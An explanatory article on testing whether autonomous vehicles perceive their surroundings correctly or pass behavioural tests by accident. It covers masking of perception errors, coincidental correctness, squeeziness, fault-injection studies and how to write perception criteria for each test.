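# Testing whether an autonomous system perceives its environment correctly or only acts correctly by accident

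## What it means to pass a test by accident

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot or a drone, acts in the physical world with little or no human control, using sensors and software to interpret its surroundings. Testers usually judge such a system by its behaviour. They run it in a situation they have set up and check that it hits nothing and reaches its destination. A system passes this test by accident when it acts correctly even though its perception of the scene was wrong or played no part in the action.

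Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, give an example from a factory yard. A delivery robot approaches two posts that stand barely farther apart than the robot is wide, and the tester wants to know whether it will drive between them or go round. It drives between them, but its software may have classified one or both of the posts as something else. In that case the tester has learned how the robot treats some other obstacle, not how it treats a narrow gap between posts. The same doubt would apply if the robot had gone round.

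In *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) give the example of a car that avoids a pedestrian. The car may do so because its software detected the pedestrian and steered clear, or because its path planner, which makes some of its choices at random, happened to pick a path that led elsewhere. The two runs can look the same to someone watching from the kerb.

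### From sensors to action

Most accounts of a driving system divide it into stages, though the stages differ a little from author to author. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) lists perception, localisation, planning and control.

The chain starts with camera, radar and lidar sensors. Lidar measures distance with laser light. One General Motors car that Fadaie describes carried five lidars, 16 cameras and 21 radars. The sensor data arrive as photon counts or voltages, as Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, and perception must turn them into statements about the surroundings, such as "a dog, about 12 metres away, on this bearing". Localisation works out where the vehicle is by comparing the lidar's cloud of points with a stored three-dimensional map.

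These results go into the world model, the system's current internal description of its surroundings and itself. Sparrow and colleagues treat it as a database that every later decision draws on, and say that its designers decide in advance what kinds of facts it can hold. The planner then predicts how other road users will move, weighs the drawbacks of the possible paths and chooses one. Control turns the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking.

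Some systems have no such chain. An end-to-end model is one learned network that maps sensor data to a path or to the controls, without necessarily producing a list of objects in between. A staged system has observation points, where testers can read an intermediate result such as the list of detected objects. An end-to-end model may still compute something equivalent to "pedestrian ahead", but its design doesn't require that result to be in a form anyone can read.

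To judge whether a system perceived a scene correctly, a tester needs ground truth, a record of what was in the scene that is established independently of the system under test. In a simulator this takes almost no extra work, since the simulator placed the objects. On a road it requires a second set of instruments. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a reference system observes the same scene as the perception system under test and the testers compare the two results. However, Sparrow and colleagues warn that a machine's world model will typically look nothing like a person's, so someone has to translate its contents before comparing them with the ground truth.

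The test oracle is the rule or procedure that decides whether a run passed. The rule is trivial for a pocket calculator, but a car in traffic can respond acceptably to the same situation in many ways, so an algorithm has to determine whether a given response was good enough. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that this algorithm itself becomes safety critical. An algorithm that checks only collisions and arrival times will pass every run in which those were acceptable, regardless of what the software detected.

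Many of these tests run in closed loop, meaning the system's actions change what happens next. The simulators that Harel and colleagues survey send sensor data to the car's software, receive its steering and acceleration commands, and update the scene to match. An open-loop test only compares proposed actions with a recording. Closed-loop testing is closer to real driving, but a system can pass despite a perception error, because software that misses a pedestrian at 60 metres may detect the same pedestrian at 20 metres and still stop the car in time.

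### Three questions about one run

Three questions sort out what happened in a run. Was the perception correct? Did the action depend on it? Was the action correct?

An action depended on the system's perception if the system would have acted differently had its report about the object been different. For example, a car that brakes for a pedestrian acted on its perception if it would have driven on had its software reported an empty road, but not if it would have done the same thing whatever the software reported. The definition also covers missed objects. If a car hits a pedestrian its software never reported, but would have braked had the software reported one, its action depended on its perception, which was wrong.

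Answering yes or no to each question gives eight outcomes. The table shows them for a car with a pedestrian crossing ahead.

| Perception correct? | Action dependent on it? | Action correct? | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The software detects the pedestrian and the car brakes for that reason | Genuine pass |
| Yes | No | Yes | The software detects the pedestrian, but the car takes a clear path it would have taken anyway | Accidental pass |
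| No | Yes | Yes | The software reports a barrier instead of a pedestrian, and the car stops for the barrier | Accidental pass |
| No | No | Yes | The software misses the pedestrian, and a path chosen at random leads elsewhere | Accidental pass |
| Yes | Yes | No | The software detects the pedestrian, and the car swerves into oncoming traffic | Planning failure |
| Yes | No | No | The software detects the pedestrian, but the planner makes no use of the detection | Failure to use a correct perception |
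| No | Yes | No | The software misses the pedestrian and the car drives on | Perception failure |
| No | No | No | The software misses the pedestrian, and the planner would have ignored a detection anyway | Two faults, one hidden behind the other |

Four of the eight cases are passes, but only the first is the kind the tester hoped for. An oracle that checks only behaviour cannot distinguish it from the other three.

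A failed test at least gives people a reason to examine the system's internals. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes test-track runs of a real car using Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. After a crash, researchers replayed the logged perception, prediction and planning, and found that Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which puts the crash in the seventh row of the table. If the pedestrian had been a few steps farther along, the same lapse could well have ended without contact, in the fourth row, and there would have been no crash to investigate.

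### Luck, wrong cues and masking

Accidental passes come about in different ways, and the remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Luck is the simplest way to pass a test by accident. A randomised planner may pick a harmless path this time but might not next time. Repeating the test is a fair defence, because a system that passed by chance should fail if the test is run often enough. Small differences in the input can also make the result depend on chance. Koopman, Kane and Black note that software may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another that looks almost identical to a human.

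Repeating a test doesn't expose a system that relies on the wrong cue, because the cue is there every time. Koopman, Kane and Black note that a car may respond to some unrelated aspect of the environment and happen to follow a safe path. The way people plan tests makes this problem worse. *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses the example of a child crossing on a painted crosswalk. A test planner will vary the child's clothing and size, the weather and the clutter in the scene, because a person would notice those things, but a learned system may be responding to something else. If it slows for the painted stripes, it will pass every variation in the plan whether or not it detects the child.

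Varying the tests at random helps only if it changes the cue the system relies on. Koopman, Kane and Black make this point about overfitting, where a system has in effect memorised the answers to a fixed test. They write that changing the geometry of the traffic is useful, but that it probably doesn't help with a classifier that has overfitted to how the objects look.

Masking occurs when later stages, or the circumstances, still produce an acceptable action despite a perception error, which hides the error even if it is frequent. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes both masked and unmasked errors in Apollo. In one simulated run, Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost the detection for a few frames, and planned a new trajectory as though nobody were there. It detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid a collision.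 In four other cases, Apollo detected the pedestrian only at close range, after it had decided on a trajectory. It slowed down in time to avoid a collision, but then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting, and never reached its destination.

An oracle that checked only for collisions with pedestrians would have passed all four cases. The researchers caught them by also checking where the car ended up. In one case, it had hit the sidewalk. A car that braked just as late and then waited would have passed that check too, and its late detection would have gone unnoticed.

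The categories overlap. When a system misses a pedestrian on an empty side of the road, the pass can count as luck, because the pedestrian was not in the vehicle's path, or as masking, because the perception error did not affect the outcome. Testing needs to establish whether the system would still pass if the same run were repeated, the scenery changed, or the situation left slightly less room for error.

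### What a record can settle and what it cannot

A tester can answer the third question from the system's behaviour, given a sound oracle. Answering the first requires comparing ground truth with a perception record, the time-stamped log of what the system reported perceiving during the run. The misclassified post is then easy to find, because the log shows a cardboard box where a post stood.

The second question is harder because a log of one run shows what happened together but not what depended on what. Suppose the log has the pedestrian correctly placed from 40 metres out, and the car begins to slow at 25 metres. The car may have slowed for the pedestrian, but it may also have slowed for a bend in the road or a set of painted stripes, since all three were present throughout. In a staged system, the log may also record which object the planner yielded to. That is good evidence, but it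 still relies on the planner's own label for what it did.

The tester has to intervene to establish whether the system's output depends on a particular feature of the scene. In a counterfactual test, the tester reruns the scene with one change, such as removing the pedestrian, and checks whether the output changes as it should. If the car still slows, the pedestrian was probably not the reason. If the planner is randomised, one run with the pedestrian and one without prove little, so the tester has to compare several of each.

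The intervention also cannot replace the record. If the car slows only when the pedestrian is there, something about the pedestrian mattered, but the car may have responded to a shadow on the road or to a shape that the software classified as a barrier. A genuine pass needs a yes to all three questions, so it needs both kinds of evidence. An end-to-end model may have no such record, in which case the tester has only behaviour, interventions and whatever can be read from the network's internal activity.

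### Where the idea comes from

The concern took its present form in 2018. That April, in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) called for "observability points" in the architecture of self-driving vehicles, to help ensure that the vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason". They were concerned with systems whose requirements are implicit in training data. Nobody has written down what such a system should treat as a pedestrian, so there is no specification to check it against.

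Two months later, Sparrow and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government, arrived at a similar requirement by considering failures. Developers must know which part of a system to repair, so the report separates faults of perception from faults of reasoning and of choice. They conclude that measures of mission performance and "black box" testing, which covers only inputs and outputs, cannot establish that a system's decisions are dependable.

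Koopman, Kane and Black wrote that a credible safety argument will probably have to show that the vehicle passed each type of test through safe operation and not by chance. They left open whether anyone can do this without first solving the hard problem of explaining what learned systems do. Later in 2019, Harel and colleagues supplied the two posts and named the remedy "perception control", meaning a check on what the system reports having seen. In the 2020 journal version, they asked for test infrastructure that logs the external environment, the system's internal state, and how its agents perceived the environment.

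The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means capturing data on perception, reasoning and planning during tests. It describes the method as emerging and short of resources, and warns that the method may not be enough to make AI components understandable. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that an agent's trustworthiness depends partly on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, which is the second of the three questions. He criticises current approaches for still judging such properties mainly by behaviour.

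*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), which assessed a self-driving system in simulation, supports his point. It reports a pass or fail for each competency, along with the share of cases that ended in a collision. The system passed "Detect and respond to cut-in vehicle" with no collisions in 36 cases, although it over-reacted in 81% of them. It also passed "Detect and respond to stopped vehicle partially blocking lane" with no collisions in 84 cases, although it kept too large a distance in 67% of them. A car that leaves that much room can misjudge the stopped vehicle's position by a fair amount and still pass.

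## How little a passed behavioural test says about perception

A behavioural test shows the tester an action, and many different perceived scenes lead to the same action. A self-driving car on a straight, quiet road holds its lane and speed whether its software reports an empty road, a van parked well clear of the lane, or a pedestrian standing still on the far pavement. It does the same if the software misses the pedestrian or reports the van as a hedge. A tester who watches the car drive on can rule out only the reports that would have made it brake or swerve, and cannot tell whether the software's actual report was correct.

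A planner reduces a long description of the surroundings to a path and a speed, so different perceptions can lead to the same behaviour, and watching that behaviour more closely doesn't show which perception produced it. Caution can make the ambiguity worse. If a car slows for anything near the kerb, it will respond in the same way to a pedestrian, a bin and a phantom detection, so an observer can infer almost nothing about what it detected, even though it behaves safely.

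### Coincidental correctness in ordinary software

Software engineers call this problem coincidental correctness, meaning that a program runs faulty code and still produces the correct output. In *PIE*, Voas (1992) proposed a way to estimate how likely a program's faults are to stay hidden in this way. The method rests on three conditions, which Voas and Miller describe in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* as necessary and sufficient for a failure. The program must execute the fault, the fault must corrupt the program's state (the values it holds in memory), and the corrupted state must reach the output. Voas and Miller call an error "cancelled" if it never reaches the output. If every error in a run is cancelled, the fault stays hidden.

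Clark and Hierons (2011), in *Squeeziness*, give a two-line example. A program should add 2 to a number and then, if the result is positive, replace it with the remainder after division by 4. The faulty version multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2. For an input of 3, the correct version reaches 5 and the faulty one reaches 9. Both leave a remainder of 1, so the test passes. For an input of −5, the intermediate results are −3 and −15. Both versions skip the remainder step, so their outputs differ and the test fails.

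In a driving system, the conditions become that the scene contains something perception gets wrong, that the world model is wrong as a result, and that the wrong entry changes the action. The third condition is close to asking whether the action depended on perception, but it can fail even when the action did. A car that stops for a pedestrian it has classified as a barrier acted on its perception, but the planner stops for both, which masks the error. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues note in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness* that robots are prone to this kind of masking because separate components do separate jobs.

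Coincidental correctness is common in ordinary programs. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) studied 395 real defects in Java software. They added a check at each defect to record whether the faulty code had run and whether it had corrupted the program's state. For every failing test, they found about 38 passing tests in which the state had been wrong. This was more common in tests that exercised large parts of a program than in tests of small units. Driving tests are probably prone to the same problem, since a drive exercises the entire system and leaves a long path along which an error can disappear.

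The ratio of 38 to 1 comes from Java libraries and can't be carried over to cars, or even from one program to another. In an earlier study that Abou Assi and colleagues summarise, 15.7% of 19,873 tests passed despite a corrupted state. Of the 148 faulty program versions in that study, 41 had no such tests, while in one version 3,133 of 3,155 tests passed this way.

### Measuring the lost information

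Clark and Hierons proposed a measure of how much a program hides, which they named squeeziness. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one out. Squeeziness is the entropy of the inputs I minus the entropy of the outputs O:

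Sq(f) = H(I) − H(O).

Here f is the program, or the part of it that comes after a possible fault. If all N inputs are equally likely and n(o) of them lead to output o, the formula becomes

Sq(f) = (1/N) Σ n(o) log₂ n(o).

Suppose a car's planner takes one of eight equally likely perceived scenes as input and outputs an action. Five of the scenes make the car drive on, two make it slow down and one makes it stop. The squeeziness is (5 × 2.32 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8, or about 1.7 bits, so the action retains about 1.3 of the 3 bits in the perceived scene. A tester who sees the car stop knows which scene it perceived, but a tester who sees it drive on can only narrow the scene down to five candidates.

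How the scenes divide among the actions matters as well as their number. Clark and Hierons compare two functions that each map six inputs to two outputs. The one that sends five inputs to the same output loses 1.935 bits of information, while the one that splits them three and three loses 1.585. A test in which nearly every perceived scene leads to "drive on" is therefore a poor test of perception, and testers can do better by choosing scenes in which a likely misperception would change the system's action.

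The original squeeziness measure assumes a deterministic program, so it does not apply to a planner that makes random choices. Ibias and Núñez study how faults are masked in non-deterministic systems. Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019) showed in *Normalised squeeziness and failed error propagation* that the original measure is unsuitable for comparing programs with different sets of inputs, and proposed a normalised version. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) planted artificial faults in programs and found a strong rank correlation between the normalised measure and the probability that an error fails to reach the output.

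Squeeziness has a further limit that matters more for driving. It counts every lost bit equally, even though a planner should discard most of what perception reports, such as the colour of a van. The measure explains why behaviour is a weak guide to perception, but a tester still has to decide which lost facts matter.

### How many runs it takes

Some simple arithmetic shows what masking does to a test programme. The figures below are illustrative and describe no real vehicle.

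Suppose perception fails in 5% of runs, and later stages or lucky circumstances mask 95% of those failures. Behaviour then fails in 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of runs. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that figure has to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

With p at 0.25%, the tester needs 1,197 runs. A tester who can observe perception directly works with p at 5% and needs 59.

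After 1,000 runs without a behavioural failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the behavioural failure rate is below about 0.3%. By the same formula, if 95% of perception failures are masked, the perception failure rate could be as high as 6%. The system in the example, which misperceives one scene in 20, would get through 1,000 runs without a behavioural failure about 8% of the time.

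The table repeats the calculation for other masking rates. The second and third columns are based on the assumption that perception fails in 5% of runs. The last column, which does not rely on this assumption, gives the highest perception failure rate consistent with 1,000 clean runs at 95% confidence.

| Masking rate | Behavioural failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure | Perception failure rate still possible after 1,000 clean runs |
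|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (perception observed directly) | 5% | 59 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 119 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 1% | 299 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 1,197 | 6% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 5,990 | 30% |

A tester who doesn't know the masking rate can't tell which row of the table applies, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal the rate. Estimating it requires counting the perception errors that did no harm.

The table also shows that behavioural failures can rise when conditions change, even if perception gets no worse. Suppose the 1,197 runs took place on wide, quiet roads and the car then moves to narrow, busy ones, where only 50% of perception failures are masked. Behavioural failures rise tenfold, from 0.25% to 2.5%.

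These results assume that runs are independent and share one failure rate. A thousand repeats of one scene in a deterministic simulator count as a single run. The results also assume that every perception failure has the same chance of being masked, and that only unmasked perception failures cause behavioural ones. Real conditions violate several of these assumptions at once. Fog makes perception fail more often and also leaves the car less room to recover, so perception failures are most common where they are least likely to be masked. The figure of 59 runs also assumes that the tester notices every perception error. If the tester's check caught only four in five, 74 runs would be needed.

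### What one pass adds

Bayes' rule gives the value of a single pass. Suppose a tester is 90% confident that a system perceives a certain kind of scene correctly. The system passes 99% of the time if its perception is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. These figures are illustrative too. After one pass, the probability that perception is right is

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80) = 0.891 / 0.971 = 91.8%.

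The pass raises the tester's probability that the system perceives correctly by less than two percentage points. A failure would change it much more, cutting it from 90% to 31%. If a system with wrong perception passed 95% of the time, a pass would raise the probability only to 90.4%.

Twelve passes in a row would raise the tester's confidence that the system perceives correctly from 90% to 99%, provided that, for a given quality of perception, each pass was independent of the others. This condition is hard to meet. If a system misses pedestrians in dark clothing and the test route always leaves them room, the twelfth pass has the same cause as the first and adds almost no evidence.

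Suppose the tester compares the system's reports with ground truth, using a check that approves 95% of correct perceptions and 5% of wrong ones. Under these assumptions, one approval raises the probability of correct perception from 90% to 99.4%, a larger increase than a dozen passed behavioural tests would give.

### Masking in driving software

Researchers measure masking by fault injection, which means introducing errors on purpose and observing their effects. In the method Voas and Miller describe for ordinary programs, testers halt the program, change the value of one variable, resume the program, and count how often the output changes. If the output changes in three trials out of ten, an error at that point has an estimated 30% chance of reaching the output.

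*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu using a tool called DriveFI, which corrupted values inside the software while it drove a simulated car. The paper counted a hazard whenever the car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or left its lane. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused no hazards. The researchers then used a statistical model of the software to select the faults likely to do the most harm, and 460 of the 561 selected faults caused hazards.

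Those 460 faults belonged to 68 of 7,200 scenes (single camera frames). Typical critical scenes were the moments when a pedestrian first entered the world model or the car began to brake. One of the three scenarios had no critical scenes, because all the other vehicles were in another lane. Random testing had mostly hit moments when an error could do no harm. The software dates from 2019 and many of the faults were corrupted commands rather than perception errors, so the numbers are of historical interest, but they show how unevenly masking is spread over a drive.

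More recent experiments inject errors directly into perception output. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) had a simulated car follow another vehicle on a highway, then removed that vehicle from the perceived scene for more than 0.4 seconds. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs, compared with none when perception worked normally. A test based only on collisions would therefore have passed almost three in four of the runs with faulty perception. In stop-and-go traffic, crashes were rarer, but the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of an obstacle rose from 2.3% to 34.6%. When the researchers inserted phantom obstacles instead, the car braked hard in 41.8% of highway runs and never hit anything.

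Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection, about half of them with error injection. Injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, or by 5.20 when the errors were missed vehicles. Because the odds started at about 0.01, the great majority of runs with injection still ended safely. The share that ended safely isn't a masking rate, because the researchers set the probability of an error at between 1% and 50%, and some runs with injection contained no error.

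With one of their error types, the car misjudged every crossing vehicle's distance from the intersection by the same proportion throughout a run, sometimes by nearly 100%. This error significantly reduced the smallest gap between the car and other vehicles. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in collisions, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Measuring distances can thus reveal an effect that counting crashes leaves uncertain, although it doesn't identify the error behind it.

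Fault-injection studies also have to account for crashes that would have happened without the fault. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises earlier work for not doing this, and compares runs with and without the fault to correct for it.

Injecting errors shows how much error a system can tolerate, but the experimenter chooses those errors. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) counted errors that the system made on its own. They tested DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end driving model that also outputs a list of detected objects, in closed-loop simulations of near-collisions. It missed the other vehicle but avoided a crash in 5.7% of episodes, and missed it and crashed in 1.2%, so about 83% of the episodes with a miss ended without a crash.

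That average combines settings with very different results. With a stationary vehicle ahead, the model missed the vehicle in 10.2% of episodes and crashed in none of those episodes, a masking rate of 100%. With an oncoming vehicle, it missed and crashed in 4.5% of episodes and missed without crashing in 1.2%, a masking rate of about 21%. A team that tested only with stationary vehicles would have seen no crashes resulting from a miss, even though misses were more common there.

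The results also include a real counterpart to the Bayesian example. DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93.1% of all episodes, but in only 92.0% of those that ended without a crash, so overall a pass slightly lowered the probability that the model had detected the vehicle. The model mostly missed vehicles it seldom hit, and it hit many oncoming vehicles that it had detected. Crashes were not a good sign of failed detection either, since the model had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of them. For oncoming vehicles alone, however, a pass raised the probability of detection from about 94% to 97%.

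The researchers counted a vehicle as missed if the model reported it less than half the times it should have (a recall below 0.5) at distances of 5 to 35 metres. The model may therefore have made a few useful detections of some missed vehicles. An end-to-end model may also react to information that never appears in its list of objects, so some of these passes could be less accidental than they look.

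Some perception errors do no harm because the hazard goes away by itself, as can happen when the vehicle in front speeds up again. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) includes this possibility in a probabilistic model of a car that must brake for hazards. In one calculation, perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000, and the planner made no mistakes when detection was on time. After 9,100 hours of driving, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.1% and that of a minor one about 0.12%, although the car would have overlooked about nine hazards by then even if it met only one an hour.

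At speeds above 15 metres per second, the same rate of perception failures in this model caused more accidents on open stretches of road than at intersections. At lower speeds, it caused more at intersections. The researchers took the frequency of hazards from recordings of human drivers, but they had to assume other values, including how often a late detection ends in an accident. The model is therefore stronger evidence that masking varies with conditions than it is for any particular amount of masking.

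### Do only outcomes matter?

One objection is that a perception error doesn't matter if the car still behaves safely, for example if its software mistakes a pedestrian for a barrier but the car avoids hitting them. No perception system is perfect, so a good design has to tolerate errors, and a high masking rate could mean that the design works. Results from Popov and colleagues give this view some support. In their model, the probability of an accident was far more sensitive to the failure rates they tried for the planner and its safety monitors than to those they tried for perception.

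The objection is sound if testers can observe enough outcomes in the conditions where the system will operate. If a million journeys on the same roads, with the same software, produce an acceptable number of injuries, the result already includes the effects of any perception errors. That much evidence is hard to get before deployment. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of an average human driver in Germany at around one per 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, a tester would need about 300,000 hours without an accident, assuming a constant rate. Testers therefore have to extrapolate from less driving in fewer places, and they need to know whether the masking will continue.

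That depends on what masks the errors. Some of the masking is deliberate. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explicitly model the errors that a controller has to tolerate, using a random process that switches detection on and off and random noise in the measurements. They derive a condition under which the car's expected squared deviation from its target state, such as the right following distance, stays within a fixed bound. The redundancy that Jha and colleagues found in the NVIDIA software is also deliberate, though less formal. Tracking keeps an object in the world model when the detector misses it in one frame, and a separate network looks for drivable space even if the object detector has made a mistake.

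Designed tolerance of this kind covers specified errors, so a tester can inject them and see whether the mechanism handles them. The guarantee from Yan and colleagues holds only for the pattern of missed detections they assumed. If a real detector loses vehicles for longer or more often, the guarantee no longer applies. A tester would have to examine the detector's output to find this out, so even a system built to tolerate perception errors needs evidence about its perception.

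Tolerance can also have a drawback. Ganiuly and colleagues tested safeguards that include waiting for a detection to persist briefly before the car brakes hard. This filters out phantom detections, but it could also delay braking for a real obstacle that has just appeared. A tester who knew only that unnecessary braking had become rarer would miss this possible delay.

A system can also pass by luck, when the scene makes its errors harmless. In the DriveFI scenario without critical moments, the errors were harmless because the other vehicles were in another lane, not because the software had absorbed them. This protection disappears as soon as one of those vehicles changes lanes, and the developers will have no warning, because their record up to that point is clean.

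Many cases fall between the two. A car may be designed to keep a long distance from the vehicle in front, which gives it time to recover from a late detection. But the developers may have chosen that distance for passenger comfort, without asking which perception errors it would cover. If an update halves the distance because passengers find the car too timid, late detections that used to be harmless can cause collisions. The developers would probably look for the fault in the update, although it was already in the perception software. Abou Assi and colleagues warn that a hidden defect in an ordinary program may also surface after a change to unrelated code.

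## Deciding what the system must perceive in each test

Before a test, testers have to write down what the system should perceive so that they can compare its reports with that description afterwards. The behavioural criterion might be that the car must not hit the pedestrian. The perception criterion specifies which object the software must report, which of the object's properties it must get right, and how early and how steadily it must report them. A run should pass only if it meets both criteria.

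*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* divides a perception specification into two parts. The concept specification lists the properties to perceive, such as a pedestrian's position, size and motion. The performance specification sets how well the software must perceive them, for example at what range and with what confidence. The concept specification is never complete for a whole driving system, but it is easier to write for a single test because the tester chose the objects in the scene.

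### How early is early enough

The latest acceptable distance follows from how far the car travels before it stops. If the car drives at speed v, takes a time t to start braking after the software confirms the pedestrian, and then brakes at a rate a, the software has to confirm the pedestrian by a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a) + m,

where m is a safety margin. A car at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with a delay of 0.5 seconds covers 5 metres before it brakes. At 5 m/s² it needs another 10 metres to stop. With a margin of 2 metres, the software must have confirmed the pedestrian by 17 metres.

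Suppose the system confirms the pedestrian at 12 metres. The car has 7 metres left when the brakes take hold and needs 10 to stop, so it would reach the pedestrian about 1.4 seconds after the confirmation, still moving at 5.5 m/s. But in this run the pedestrian notices the car and steps back onto the kerb in time. The car slows and crosses the spot where the pedestrian had been without hitting anyone. It meets the behavioural criterion even though the system confirmed the pedestrian 5 metres later than the perception criterion requires.

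The distance must be calculated separately for each test. At 15 m/s the same car needs 32 metres, and at 10 m/s on a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s² it needs nearly 24. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work that applied a rule of this kind, with a delay and a margin, to lane detection, but says the rule is probably not the best one for moving objects.

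A moving object may not be visible at the required distance. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van when the car is 14 metres away, no software could have confirmed them at 17 metres. The criterion then needs a time limit, such as 0.3 seconds, that starts when the sensors have a clear view. Whether the car should have passed the van more slowly is a separate question about planning.

### What the software has to get right

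The full criterion for the pedestrian at 17 metres might look like this. The tolerances are illustrative, and a real team would derive them from its own planner and margins.

| Property | Requirement | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An object reported from 17 metres onwards | The car drives on |
| Class | Pedestrian | The software forecasts that a "post" will stay where it is |
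| Position | Within 0.5 metres | The planner places the pedestrian outside the car's path |
| Speed | Within 0.5 m/s, in the right direction | The planner expects the pedestrian to have cleared the road |
| Steadiness | No gap longer than 0.2 seconds until the pedestrian has left the road | The planner drops the pedestrian and replans |

Testers need to check these properties together. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same object detector on camera images at a low and a high resolution and passed the results to a braking controller. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software estimated that it was inside, and the controller braked hard. A tester who checked only whether the software had detected the bus would have preferred the high-resolution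 version, even though it led to the worse decision.

The required detection distance also depends on how many consecutive detections the planner needs. If it waits for three at ten frames a second, it confirms the pedestrian 0.2 seconds after the first detection. At 10 m/s the vehicle travels 2 metres in that time, so the software must first detect the pedestrian at least 19 metres away to confirm them by 17 metres.

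After confirmation, the permissible gap in detections depends on how long the software keeps tracking an object it no longer detects. In the system that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines, the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. A tester of that system could set the limit in frames. The paper counts a miss as hazardous only inside a region of interest, so missing a car elsewhere doesn't count toward the limit.

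A system may detect an object confidently and then lose it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports two real-world runs in which a person partly blocked the view. At 10 mph, the software's confidence started high and then dropped, which the paper classes as unsafe. At 25 mph, the researchers compared its confidence in a stop sign with a threshold of 0.75 and a stopping distance of 19 metres, and found that detection failed throughout the critical stretch. The slower run could have passed a test that required only an initial confident detection.

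### Locating the fault

When a run fails, the perception criterion also helps show which part of the system needs repair. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish flawed perception, poor reasoning and bad choices. In their example, a Doppler radar, which detects objects by their motion, feeds a system that alerts a human operator to threats, but the operator keeps missing one type of threat. There are five possible explanations, which look the same from outside: the radar may not be detecting the threat, the perception software may be misclassifying it, the system may have concluded that it doesn't warrant an alert, the system may have chosen a poor way of giving the alert, or the operator may be failing to notice an adequate alert.

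The car that confirmed the pedestrian at 12 metres had flawed perception. If it had confirmed them at 20 metres but forecast that they would wait at the kerb, its reasoning would have been poor. If it had forecast the crossing correctly and driven on to save time, it would have made a bad choice, which Sparrow and colleagues define as one that conflicts with the system's goals even though the system understands the world completely and correctly.

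They also apply the scheme to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They wrote before investigators had finished and stressed that their explanations were speculative. The software might have misclassified the pedestrian as something harmless, like a plastic bag, or misjudged where she was relative to the road, and either would be a fault of perception. It might instead have predicted that she would be out of the way in time, which would be a fault of reasoning. Or it might have identified the hazard and left the response to the safety driver.

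A system's world model can be incorrect, meaning that it contradicts ground truth, or incomplete, meaning that it lacks something the system needs for a good decision, even if everything in it is true. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car braking on ice. Feedback from the wheels may not be enough, and the car might brake better if its world model included the temperature, the recent weather or the road surface. The information can also be too coarse. Knowing that it rained in the past week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour.

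Comparing a world model with ground truth reveals errors but can miss omissions. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², the car in the example needs 57 metres to stop instead of 17. It could report the pedestrian's class, position and speed perfectly from 30 metres and still hit them, because its world model doesn't include the ice. The tester therefore has to work out what information the decision requires before choosing what to compare.

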